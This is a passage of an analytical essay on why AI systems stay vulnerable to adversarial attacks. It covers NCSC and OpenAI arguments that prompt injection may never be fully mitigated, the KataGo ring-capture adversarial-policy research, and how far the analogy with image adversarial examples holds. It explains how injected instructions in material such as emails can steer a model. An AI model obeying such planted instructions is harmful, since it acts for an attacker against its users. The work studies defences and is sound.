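In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, attributes prompt injection to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. In SQL injection, a database runs text typed into a website as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix because they only predict the next token and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

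Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation, similarly called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

OpenAI reaches nearly the same conclusion for a different reason. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Its later *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants. Recognising such an attack can be as hard as recognising a lie, and often has to be done without the necessary context.

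A model with separate channels could still be manipulated, just as a person who knows who sent an email can still believe a false claim in it. Separation is also difficult when users want outside material to affect what the model does, as when they ask it to read new emails and take whatever action the emails require. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training models to tell trusted from untrusted instructions. This directly addresses confusion between the two but does not guarantee that the model will judge every claim correctly.

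Neither organisation attributes the problem to high-dimensional geometry. Both recommend measures that limit the damage even if the model remains fragile, such as denying it access to powerful tools while it reads messages from strangers, or asking the user to confirm risky actions. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person could, so it does not regard the present level of weakness as fixed.

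### Programs that beat every human but lose to a weak opponent

Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, provides a test outside images and text. The rules determine the winner, and the program has no instructions to confuse with data. An unexploitable strategy exists in principle but is far too complicated to compute. Weaknesses are therefore not inherent in the game, but a practical program will have some.

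Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent used about 14% as much training computation as KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

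Looking further ahead helped KataGo, much as longer reasoning helps language models. But even with 10 million steps of search per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the research team also learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness and trained a new opponent against each changed program. The last column gives each opponent's win rate when the program used 65,536 search steps per move. KataGo needs about 64 steps to play at a superhuman level, while Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer program reaches top human level at 32,768.

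| Change to the program | Losses to earlier opponents | Losses to a newly trained opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo's developers added positions with rings to its training | None against Wang and colleagues' opponent | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive opponents | A few percent | 42% |
| A vision transformer replaced the convolutional network | 2.5%, with only 512 search steps | 78% |

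The transformer result counts against an implementation-level cause, because replacing the convolutional layers, which researchers had suspected, did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the cause is more likely to be self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, or deep learning in general. Either would be a method-level cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter the positions that expose its mistakes.

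A shortage of varied training examples could also contribute. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed opponent takes little computation, and they suggest that training against enough different attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so better methods of finding attacks could make a large difference.

The opponent creates these losing positions with legal moves over a whole game, not by making small changes to ordinary positions. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no obvious counterpart to the fixed perturbation size in image tests. They ask instead whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs, and whether more search fixes the mistakes.

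Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Lan and colleagues that is closer to the image case. Adding two chosen moves to a position made KataGo play badly when it used little search, although a deeper search showed that the moves had hardly changed its chances of winning. Wang and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because anyone who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

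### How far the analogy goes

The comparison with images is strongest for text classifiers like Howe and colleagues' spam filter, where the attacker chooses from a defined set of changes and the correct label stays fixed. It is weaker for jailbreaks, which may involve rewriting the whole request and exploiting an unclear rule. It is weakest for prompt injection, because an image classifier has no instructions for an attacker to imitate.

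Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres task is a closer parallel to Go. In that task, 20 million random tests found no errors, but a deliberate search found them easily. Self-play can miss KataGo's mistakes in a similar way. In both cases, a training method that rewards good performance on the inputs it usually produces gives little protection on inputs that an attacker selects. The same could be true of language models, so the explanation based on training method carries over to them as a hypothesis. But almost every input on the spheres is close to an error, and nobody has shown this for Go positions or ordinary text. These failures therefore don't support the claim that high dimension itself makes fragility inevitable.
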